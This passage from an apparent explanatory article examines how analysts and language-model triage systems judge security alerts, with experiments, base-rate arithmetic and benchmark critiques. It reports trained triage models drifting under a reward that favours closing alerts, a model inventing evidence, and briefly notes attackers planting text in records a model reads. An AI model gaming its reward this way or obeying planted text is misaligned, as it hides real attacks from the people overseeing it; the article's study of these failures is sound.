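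The second group escalated more false alerts than the first, but only because it saw more of them. It escalated about 23% of the false alerts it saw, a share no higher than the first group's. In both groups, the odds of being true were roughly three times as high for escalated alerts as for all alerts. For all alerts, the odds were 1 to 1 in the first group and about 1 to 6 in the second.

The practical advice still holds after this correction. Whoever investigates the escalated alerts will waste much less time if the detector raises fewer false alarms. But this saving comes from the detector, and there is no sign that the junior analysts judge alerts any better.

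The same mistake affects a finding about expertise in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019), a master's thesis on this experiment. Roden reports that the two participants with security experience had a precision of 77%, much higher than the others. But both were in the first group, which averaged 75% in the thesis.

Although the median hit rates were similar, the experiment can't rule out that more false alarms made people miss a good many attacks. Each person in the second group saw only seven true alerts, so one decision changed a person's hit rate by 14 percentage points. The group's mean hit rate was nine points below the first group's, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 points higher to 21 points lower.

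### The answer key and the slower pace

The result for hit rates also depends on the answer key. The thesis counted two true alerts for the second group instead of seven. On that key, the second group's mean hit rate was 98%, compared with 84% for the first group. Roden concluded that analysts who see many false alarms become "an ideal anomaly detector". However, he had designed one of the two true alerts to be obvious. On the later key, the second group's mean hit rate was lower than the first group's.

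Five alerts seem to have changed from false to true between the two keys. *Cry Wolf simulated events*, the project's data page, lists two versions of the alert set that differ in the time between logins for five alerts, and these may be the same five. The first group may have been affected too. Its lowest hit rate was 31%, which is possible with 29 true alerts (9 out of 29) but not with 25. If there were 29 true alerts and 21 false ones, the two estimates of the share of false alerts the group escalated would nearly agree, at 27% and 29%. This is only a guess, because the analysis left out "I don't know" answers, which could also produce a rate like 31%. The predicted precision for the second group would still be about 30%.

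The base rate doesn't explain the slower pace as easily. The second group averaged 21.4 seconds per alert, and the first group 15.6. The mix of alerts could account for this difference only if people took about 24 seconds to judge a false alert and under 8 for a true one. That gap seems large, but the researchers didn't compare the times for true and false alerts.

A likelier cause is how people were assigned to the groups. Assignment was random according to the published paper, but according to Roden, he put all 20 students from one course in the first group by mistake, then balanced the numbers with later participants. The 11 people who had volunteered from outside the two courses were slower, averaging 23.6 minutes, and most of them were in the second group. If all 11 were in that group, the rest of it averaged about 16 minutes, only 15% longer than the first group. Roden also suspected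 that some students had rushed through the task to earn course credit, and three-quarters of the fastest 25% were in the first group.

Roden and Layman found that only 16% of people in the second group judged the hardest alert correctly. Four of the alerts that proved too hard for the first group involved a phone abroad that connects through its home country. The playbook explains this pattern, but only in a line near the end.

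### When rare attacks are harder to catch

Psychologists have found in many tasks that people miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, a pattern they call the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock tested it with phishing and malicious attachments in 2018. As Roden describes the experiment, thirty people each judged 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, depending on their group. They first practised on 20 emails, half of them attacks, and had to catch at least 80% of those attacks to continue. Accuracy fell as attacks became rarer, slowly at first and then steeply, and people in the 1% group were the least accurate and the slowest. Each of them saw only three attacks, so if the three groups were equal in size, the result for that group is based on about 30 attacks.

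Rarity could do this by raising people's threshold or by lowering their d′. *Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021), a study from Sandia National Laboratories, offers some evidence of a higher threshold. Participants searched for a perfect letter T among Ls in 1,000 trials over about two hours. Depending on the group, 500, 100 or 10 of the trials contained a T, or only the last one did. The researchers then used the same four proportions for attackers at the fence of a simulated facility, where birds, other animals and weather set off false alarms. Participants could watch the five seconds before and after each alarm, as well as live video. The attackers were too easy to spot, and only 12 people took part, none of them recruited as security professionals. Even so, rarer attacks made people lean towards answering "no threat", as the researchers had expected.

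Dutt and colleagues' 2012 experiment suggests that the rarity of threats can also affect d′. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* reports that participants trained on alerts of which either 52% or 12% were threats, then judged a new set with 32% threats. Those who had trained with frequent threats caught more threats in the new set and raised fewer false alarms. A lower threshold would have increased both hits and false alarms, so they must have been better at distinguishing threats from harmless alerts, probably because they had seen more real threats.

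A person who adjusts fully to rare attacks can be right more often and yet miss most of them. Suppose the people in the second impossible-travel group had known that only 7 of their 50 alerts were true, and had wanted to make as few errors as possible. With the usual two normal curves of equal width, they should have raised their threshold, compared with a group whose alerts are half true, by:

shift = ln(43/7) / d′

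The first group's average rates give a d′ of about 1.4, so the shift is about 1.3 standard deviations. That shift would have raised their share of correct decisions from 76% to about 88%, but they would have caught only about two of the seven attacks. Their threshold actually seems to have been only about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the first group's. They got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn from 50 alerts how few were true.

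Rarity therefore seems most likely to lower the hit rate when attacks are very rare, people have time to get used to that, and their training included few attacks. The impossible-travel experiment met none of these conditions. In the second group, 14% of the alerts were true, and everyone practiced on the same five alerts, two of which were true. A working SOC may meet all three conditions. On the network with 18 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, the share of true alerts is close to the 1% at which people did worst with emails, and analysts see that mix for months.

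This gives a team another reason to raise a detector's threshold, because analysts may then catch a larger share of the attacks that still trigger alerts. Adding test attacks to the queue might also help, but raising the share of true alerts from about 2% to 10% would require about nine test attacks for every 100 alerts, which is a lot of extra work for an effect that may be small. Removing false alarms altogether has a drawback too. Speed and colleagues point out that operators might then never see an alarm.

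### When the attacker can choose

All these experimenters decided how often attacks occurred, but on a real network the attacker decides. In *Learning About the Effects of Alert Uncertainty in Attack and Defend Decisions*, Aggarwal, Moisan and colleagues (2020) studied a game in which, for 100 rounds, one player chose whether to attack and the other chose whether to defend. A detector reported either a threat or no threat to the defender. After each round, both players learned what the other had done.

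A defender gained 5 points for stopping an attack, lost 15 for ignoring one, and lost 5 for defending when there was no attack. Defending was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack was above 20%, by the same rule as for acting on an alert. The table compares how often 100 defenders in an earlier experiment by the same group chose to defend with how often they would defend at the game's equilibrium. At equilibrium, neither player could gain by changing strategy.

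| Detector | Rounds in which people defended | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 67% |
| Right 10% of the time | 46% | 9% |
| Right 50% of the time | 60% | 67% |
| Right 90% of the time | 29% | 9% |

A detector that is right 10% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, because the defender can do the opposite of what it suggests. People partly worked this out, defending more often when the 10% detector reported no threat. With the 90% detector, they defended less than half as often as people without a detector, mostly because they believed its reports of no threat. A manager who judged vigilance by how often people defend would wrongly conclude that an accurate detector had made them careless.

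In a new experiment with 136 people, the detector worked in only half of the rounds. People again defended less with the 90% detector than with the 50% one, but they defended about equally often with the 10% and 50% detectors. A computer model that selected actions using stored results from past rounds predicted behaviour well only for the 50% detector.

At equilibrium, attackers facing either informative detector would attack in 3% of rounds. The human attackers instead attacked about as often whatever the detector's accuracy. If real attackers do become more selective when they know a good detector is in use, attacks will be rarer and so perhaps harder for analysts to catch.

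### Verdicts in working SOCs

The laboratory participants were mostly students or people recruited online, but *False alarms and incorrect rejections in an information security center* classified 45,142 decisions by security operators at a bank as hits, misses, false alarms or correct rejections. The operators raised more false alarms when incidents made up a larger share of events, but misses were not correlated with that share.

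A lower threshold when incidents are common would explain the extra false alarms, but it should also have reduced misses. The study treats the share of incidents as an indirect sign of mental effort, so harder work may have caused extra misses that cancelled out the reduction. The bank may also never have learned of many of its misses. A correlation doesn't show how common either error was.

Moosmann and colleagues measured accuracy directly by giving 12 full-time analysts six real cases from their own SOC. The cases were several weeks old, so the analysts were unlikely to remember them. The analysts had 30 minutes, their usual tools and a sheet of key information. For each case, they had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and explain why in their own words.

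| Case | Answer key | Correct decisions, of 12 | Correct explanations, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own scheduled scan | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allows | False | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's control server | True | 9 | 5 |
| A computer's routine check that it is online | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions on an unstable Wi-Fi connection | False | 9 | 3 |
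| A malicious script that security software quarantined | True | 10 | 4 |

The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. Calling every case false would have been right 67% of the time, so their accuracy was good but not as impressive as the 83% suggests. They gave 57 explanations for their 60 correct decisions, and the researchers accepted 22 of the explanations, or 39%, although the totals for the six cases add up to 23.

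The answer key may be wrong for one case. The paper scores it as a false alarm, but according to a footnote, it was a true alarm and the machine that made the online check should never have done so. If the footnote is right, the analysts' accuracy was 75%.

Moosmann and colleagues compare their result with a 2024 study by Kersten and colleagues, in which four analysts judged ten alerts each and were right 36 times out of 40. They took a median of ten minutes per alert, about twice the time available for each of the six cases in the Moosmann study. The four analysts were also thinking aloud, which probably slowed them down.

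Excluding blank answers, the 12 analysts recognised 83% of the true cases and called 11% of the false ones true. At those rates, they would escalate about 15 of the 18 true alerts on the example network each day, along with 109 of the 1,000 false ones, so nearly nine in ten of the alerts they escalated would be false. The students in the first impossible-travel group would escalate about 14 true alerts and 280 false ones. These estimates assume that neither the rarity of attacks nor the workload affects anyone's judgement.

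### Right decisions with wrong reasons

One of the 12 analysts judged all six cases correctly but explained only one of them. The gap between judging and explaining was biggest for the developers' traffic, which 11 participants judged correctly but only one could explain. Some said they had judged by what felt normal.

The analysts were short of time, and Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some may have known the cause of an alert but explained it badly. The researchers also set a high standard, rejecting explanations that merely called an event suspicious or normal, or copied the alert's name. Three people rated the answers and initially agreed on 82% of the ratings.

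An analyst's reasons for closing an alert still matter for her trust in the detector, because they affect which later alerts she believes. If one analyst closes the alert about the developers because she knows the rule that allows their traffic, and another closes it because the traffic looks ordinary, both correctly count a false alarm against the detector. But the second may come to expect false alarms about all such traffic, and only the first has a reason to look again when the same traffic comes from a machine that the rule doesn't cover.

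An analyst who correctly judges a true alert may only be repeating the detector's verdict. One participant justified calling the script malicious by noting that the security software had recognised it as malicious, but that reason would apply equally to false alerts. An analyst who always reasoned this way would escalate every alert and leave the odds that an alert is true unchanged, whereas the students' judgments roughly tripled them. She might also trust the detector more each time she agreed with it, without ever checking whether it was right.

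Managers can't easily tell whose reasons are sound, because neither confidence nor experience was a reliable guide. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations. The three strongest performers compared several log fields with the database of the organisation's machines. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database. Roden cites a related experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, in which knowledge of the particular network helped people detect attacks more than general expertise did.

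The study can't show whether better reasons lead to better decisions, because the researchers never accepted an explanation when the decision was wrong. A SOC could test this by giving its analysts pairs of alerts that differ in one important fact. For example, the same traffic could come from a developer's machine in one alert and from a machine in the accounts department in the other. An analyst who closed both would be right about the first, but probably for a reason that would lead them to miss an intruder.

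## Language models that close alerts before a person sees them

If a language model reads alerts first and closes the ones it classes as harmless, analysts may never see them. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One of them, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language model to triage impossible-travel alerts. Most of the practitioners preferred a model that assists analysts with triage in general to one that takes over the work.

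### From alert to verdict

The model starts with the text of one alert. For the Seattle and Moscow logins, that might be the account name, the two cities, the times and the internet providers. The model then outputs a request for a search, such as one for the account's other logins that week. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. This repeats until the model outputs a decision to close or escalate the alert, with a justification. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai and colleagues let models look up related alerts, search the records for a user or an address, count alerts over a period and look for unusual spikes.

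Some designs give the model evidence so that it doesn't have to search for it. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Jérémy Canale gave the model up to 25 of the events behind each alert, along with tables that link people to their devices. The model returned a verdict and a stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the verdict was "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the software closed the alert.

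Language models are attractive for this work because they can cost much less than analysts. The most expensive design that Tsegai and colleagues tested cost about 11 cents an alert. At that price, a model could read all 1,018 daily alerts on the example network for about $110 a day. Analysts would cost about $5,100 a day if they spent $5 worth of time on each alert.

### Three detectors in series

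The model is a third detector, between the software that raises alerts and the analyst. The rates multiply, as they did for the software and the analyst alone:

combined hit rate = H₁ × H₂ × H₃

combined false-alarm rate = F₁ × F₂ × F₃

H₁ and F₁ are the first detector's hit and false-alarm rates on all events. H₂ and F₂ are the model's rates on the alerts the detector raised, and H₃ and F₃ are the analyst's rates on the alerts the model passed on. Each stage multiplies the odds that an alert is true by its H/F, so an extra stage can raise precision, but it can't raise the overall hit rate.

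The model's performance depends on the detection stage before it. In one of Canale's comparisons, 37% of all attacks reached analysts when the model worked behind one detection stage and 67% when the same model worked behind a better one, with 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases. A vendor's figure for a model behind somebody else's detector is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform behind a SOC's own. The analyst's rates may change too, because the remaining false alarms are those the model couldn't rule out and are probably harder to judge than the average false alarm.

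### A filter that also removes attacks

Canale's paper is a single-author preprint, and its main results come from a simulated network of 200 people, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. He compared detectors by the share of attacks they found within a limit of ten false alarms a day. Rules that match single events against known bad patterns found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. They found none within the limit. A detector that added up weak signals about the same person or device, and gave less weight to rules that fire often, found 49% within it. Tuning the rules and spreading some of the suspicion to linked people and devices raised that share to 71%. None of these detectors used a language model.

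He then put language models from Google behind the detector that adds up weak signals. This two-day run included 73 attacks, and the detector had raised an alert for 39 of them.

| Triage | False alarms a day | Detected attacks left with no alert | Share of all attacks that reached analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 39 | 53% |
| Gemini flash-lite, a small model | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) | 30% |
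| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) | 37% |
| Flash-lite, allowed to close only lower-risk alerts at high confidence | 7.3 | 11 of 39 (28%) | 38% |

Both unrestricted models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but also a third or more of the attacks that the detector had found. These shares come from one run and are imprecise. Even if the attacks were independent, the 95% interval for the share of attacks that Gemini 4 removed is about 19% to 46%. No answer cited an event that was missing from the model's input, so invented evidence wasn't the cause. Attackers can make these errors worse by writing text into the records a model reads.

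Common measures of these tools' performance would not show which attacks were missed because a tool closed the alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists results that include 40% fewer false positives with one tool and 37% less investigation time with another. A tool that closed every alert, including those for real attacks, would score better on both measures.

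It is also unclear whether the model did better than a higher threshold would have. In Canale's other simulated runs, raising the threshold of the same kind of detector cut false alarms from 30 a day to 10, but it also reduced the share of attacks found from 62% to 49%, a loss of about a fifth of the detected attacks. The restricted version of flash-lite cut false alarms somewhat further and lost 28% of the detected attacks. The runs differ too much for a close comparison, but the model has no obvious advantage.

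### A fixed policy decides first

Canale got much better results from a pipeline that limits the model in advance. It starts with the better detection stage, which also spreads suspicion to linked people and devices. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. The model judges only the rest, and it can close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

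Over three two-day runs, the detection stage found 127 of 209 attacks (61%) and raised 17.8 false alarms a day. Analysts would have received alerts for 102 of the detected attacks whatever Gemini 4 did, so only 25 depended on its output. Gemini 4 cut the false alarms to 5.8 a day and kept at least one alert open for each of the 25 attacks. It did close 109 alerts that contained events from attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

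The model removed none of the 25 attacks at stake, but with so few attacks, its true loss rate could still be around 12%. On three new runs, the pipeline again produced 5.8 false alarms a day, but the share of attacks that reached analysts fell to 57%, and the model removed four attacks.

The pipeline did far worse on unfamiliar attacks. It found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the types held back from tuning. The model removed none of the detected attacks in those runs, so the other 67 unfamiliar attacks were missed before it saw them. A policy that stops a model from closing attacks can't recover attacks that raised no alert.

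The confidence requirement is also a weak safeguard if the model's stated confidence carries no information. Canale trained a small open model to do the same job, and it gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. One version removed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict.

### What the training rewarded

Canale trained some versions of the small model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards high-scoring answers. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. It gained half a point for sending an attack to an analyst and nothing for sending a false alarm. The score also depended on the evidence that the model cited.

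Suppose an alert has a probability p of being an attack. On average, closing it scores (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, and sending it to an analyst scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores better whenever p is below 0.4. The scoring treats closing an attack as only 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary review, whereas the earlier estimate for a SOC was 50,000 times. On the example network, where 1.8% of alerts are true, a model that maximized its average score would close nearly every alert.

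The trained models moved in that direction. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. Afterwards it wrongly closed between 43% and 86%, depending on the run. Canale suggests that the scoring may be a cause but says he can't test this directly. A fivefold penalty for closing an attack gave mixed results. Whatever the cause, a SOC that buys a trained triage model should ask what counted as an error in training and how heavily each error was penalized.

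### The example network with a model in front

Suppose a model closes 90% of the false alarms on the example network and 35% of the alerts raised by real attacks. The 1,000 daily false alarms fall to 100, and the 18 hits fall to about 12. Precision rises from 1.8% to about 10%, because the model multiplies the odds that an alert is true by 0.65/0.10, or 6.5. The combined hit rate of the detector and the model is 0.90 × 0.65, or 59%.

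Whether this is an improvement depends on how many alerts the team can open. The last column of the table assumes one analyst who opens 100 alerts a day in no particular order and recognises every attack she opens. The third row uses results from the first three runs of the policy-limited pipeline, in which the model removed two thirds of the false alarms and no attacks.

| Arrangement | False alarms a day | True alerts a day | Attacks found in 100 checks |
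|---|---|---|---|
| No model, original threshold | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Model free to close alerts | 100 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| Model limited by a policy | 326 | 18 | 5.2 |
| No model, higher threshold | 85 | 15 | 15 |

The unrestricted model closes the alerts for six real attacks a day, but the analyst still finds almost six times as many attacks as before, because she used to spend most of her checks on false alarms. An overloaded team finds more attacks with this model than with the limited one. A team that could open all 344 alerts the limited model passes on would find 18 attacks, so limiting the model is worthwhile only if there are enough staff to check those alerts.

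The last row has the best results, and it needs no language model. Those results depend on the normal curves assumed earlier, which may make a high threshold look better than it is. A model that can look up new evidence might also do better on a real network than one that only rereads the same events. But a higher threshold is still the right comparison for any triage model, because it takes almost no effort to try.

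### Five approaches and 1,247 alerts

Tsegai and colleagues tested models that had to find their own evidence. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network through a working alert system and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by attacks. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, triaged each alert in five ways. In the simplest, it made a few searches and decided. In the others, it searched step by step, took a majority vote of three investigations, reviewed its own verdict, or answered checking questions about its verdict.

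All five approaches missed a large share of attack alerts, from 40.4% with the simplest to 70.2% with the checking questions. Reviewing its own work made the model less accurate. The self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but overturned 79 right ones, and the checking questions corrected 25 but overturned 132.

Empty search results were a large part of the problem. When the step-by-step approach found no records, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. A search can come back empty because nothing happened, or because it covered the wrong hour or the wrong machine. Closing an alert because the searches were empty resembles an operator assuming that all is well because a detector is silent, except that the model also selected where to search.

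Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third makes the final decision. AIDA can close an alert only if it has found positive evidence of a harmless cause or has searched thoroughly. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts.

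Part of this gain comes from a lower threshold for escalating alerts. The simplest approach's published scores imply that it escalated 1 of the 1,022 benign alerts, while AIDA escalated 12. Under the usual assumption of normal curves, lowering the threshold that much would by itself have raised the hit rate from 60% to about 86%. AIDA reached 97%, so it also seems to have separated attacks from benign alerts better, although this estimate is very rough because it relies on the simplest approach's single false alarm.

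The first agent's instructions and the evidence it gathered probably account for most of the improvement. The argument between the agents doesn't explain the extra hits, because all 31 verdicts that the final agent changed were benign alerts that the first agent had marked for escalation and the final agent closed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone caught 50, the same number as the full system.

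### Two rules nearly solve the benchmark

The high hit rate is less informative than it seems because two detection rules about web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones.

| Method | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Benign alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest of the five approaches | 91 | 1 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 |
| Escalate if either web-error rule raised the alert | 5 | 0 |

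A one-line filter that uses only the rule number would produce fewer misses and fewer false alarms than AIDA. Nobody could have written that filter without seeing the answers, and it would work poorly on a real website, where broken links and faulty software cause the same errors all day. But the benchmark hardly tests whether a system can tell an attack from a harmless event that set off the same rule, which is what makes triage hard in a SOC.

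The 220 alerts also came from only two activities, a search for hidden directories on a web server and a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. The simplest approach escalated 86 of the 126 alerts about the first and 47 of the 94 about the second. An analyst would therefore have learned of both activities, even though the approach missed 40% of the alerts. Only five attack alerts came from other activities. AIDA missed all three about a scan for network services and one of the two about an intruder gaining higher privileges, which is the more dangerous stage of an attack.

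The developers adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. This is normal practice and kept the test alerts separate, but the instructions may suit this recording better than they would suit another network. AIDA's results on a second recording with more varied attacks are somewhat reassuring, since it caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and escalated two benign ones. Its F1 score on the same 300 alerts also varied with the choice of model, from 0.10 to 0.95 across five open models, and one of the smallest models scored highest.

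### High accuracy on prepared cases

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) reported much better results for triage in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. They tested 11 language models on two sets of alerts. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right on 96% of the 100 alerts in one set and 88.6% of the 35 in the other.

Half of the alerts in the larger set were true, compared with 5 of the 35 in the smaller one. Calling every alert in the smaller set false would have given 30 correct answers (85.7%), one fewer than the model's 31. Its 96% accuracy on the larger set is more impressive, but accuracy doesn't show which errors the model made. If all four errors in that set were attacks it closed, it missed 8% of the attacks, and if all four were false alarms, it missed none.

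Tsegai and colleagues point out that each alert also came with a file of the relevant network traffic. The model had to interpret the file but did not have to search a company's records for evidence, so it could not make errors by searching badly. The two studies used different models and alerts, and neither shows how much of the gap is due to the prepared evidence. A SOC should expect results like the 96% only if the right evidence for each alert has already been collected.

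### What analysts would see

A model that closes alerts changes what analysts learn about the whole system. With higher precision, analysts would probably act on more of the alerts they see, as people did in the experiments on false alarms. If they matched their responses to precision, they would go from acting on one attack every three days to more than one a day. Analysts who check alerts should also benefit from having fewer of them, because people in those experiments could not keep up their checking when they were overloaded. Attacks would also make up a larger share of the queue, which might make each one easier to recognise.

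Analysts wouldn't see the six attacks a day that the model closed, because nothing about them would appear in the queue. To an analyst, these attacks would look the same as ones the detector missed. People in the experiments relied less on the absence of an alert after they learned about misses, but here analysts wouldn't learn about them. Even if they did, their reliance would look well founded, because 99.3% of the closed alerts would be harmless.

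Trust could therefore rise as the hit rate falls. With the illustrative weights used earlier for the Beta model, an analyst who counts only the alerts she sees would increase her trust about sixfold, from 0.006 to 0.04, while the share of attacks that reach her would fall from 90% to 59%. If she had been overloaded before, she would also be finding more attacks than she used to. She would have good reason to credit the model for that, but she would have no way to see the attacks whose alerts it had closed.

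Feedback from analysts could make the model worse in the same way. Analysts will complain about the false alarms it passes on, but they can't complain about attacks they never hear of. A team that adjusts the model in response will tend to make it close more alerts. Thurner and colleagues found that as practitioners handed more work to language models, their concern shifted from false positives to attacks missed through over-reliance.

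### Evidence from one working SOC

The closest field evidence comes from a tool that leaves the final decision to people. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a university SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The team built an assistant that investigates an alert and drafts a report, which an analyst edits before closing the case. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 cases. The table compares the verdicts, and some of its cells are calculated from the published totals.

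| Verdict in the model's draft | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 cases) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 cases) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 cases) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts in this SOC changed 36 of the model's verdicts, and 34 of the changes made the case less serious. They corrected false alarms but never overturned a benign verdict, so the records contain no case in which they caught an attack that the model had called harmless.

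That may be because all 38 benign drafts were right, which could easily happen when attacks are rare. Nobody checked the cases independently, and the analysts chose which ones to give the assistant, so the study can't separate justified reliance from over-reliance. The analysts were not careless. One noticed that a draft contained a web address found nowhere in the evidence, and asked the model where it had come from.

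Analysts used the assistant much more once it began to attach screenshots of its searches. They had used it on three cases in the first four weeks, and they used it on 105 in the next two months. By the end, one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Banstola and colleagues conclude that people adopt such a tool when they can verify its output quickly. Analysts can confirm from a screenshot that a search result is real, but not that the model searched in the right place, and the models in the benchmark often searched in the wrong one. Analysts wouldn't see even the screenshot for alerts that a model closes by itself.

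A search for experiments from 2026 found none that measured how analysts' trust, compliance or reliance changes when a language model closes alerts before they see them. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) comes closest. It measured trust and how often participants changed their first judgement of an alert after reading an AI system's explanation, but they had judged those alerts themselves. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a trial on how to display confidence. Tsegai and colleagues leave how analysts would use AIDA's records to future work, and Banstola and colleagues considered controlled experiments infeasible in a working SOC.

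The predictions about trust and reliance are therefore inferences from experiments with simpler alarms. Researchers could test them directly by giving analysts a queue from which a model had already removed some alerts, and letting them reopen any of those. They could then show half of the analysts an attack whose alert the model had closed, and compare how often each half looked at closed alerts afterwards.

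### Checking the closed alerts

A team can check what its model closes without waiting for that experiment, because closed alerts are much easier to audit than events that never raised an alert. On the example network, reviewing 100 random closed alerts a day would find a missed attack about every day and a half, compared with about every 14 years for 100 random events a day that raised no alert.

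Auditing closed alerts leaves the analyst fewer checks for the alerts that the model passed on. If she spent ten of her 100 daily checks on closed alerts, she would find a wrongly closed attack about every two weeks, compared with about one attack a day if she spent those ten on alerts that the model had passed on. A small audit is still worthwhile, mainly for what she learns about the model, especially after a change to its instructions or to the detector in front of it.

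The team could measure the loss faster by planting test attacks. If 40 of them raised an alert and the model closed the alerts for 14, the true loss would probably be within about 15 percentage points of 35%. The team would have to include types of attack that nobody had used to tune the system, since results on familiar and unfamiliar types can differ as widely as in Canale's simulation.
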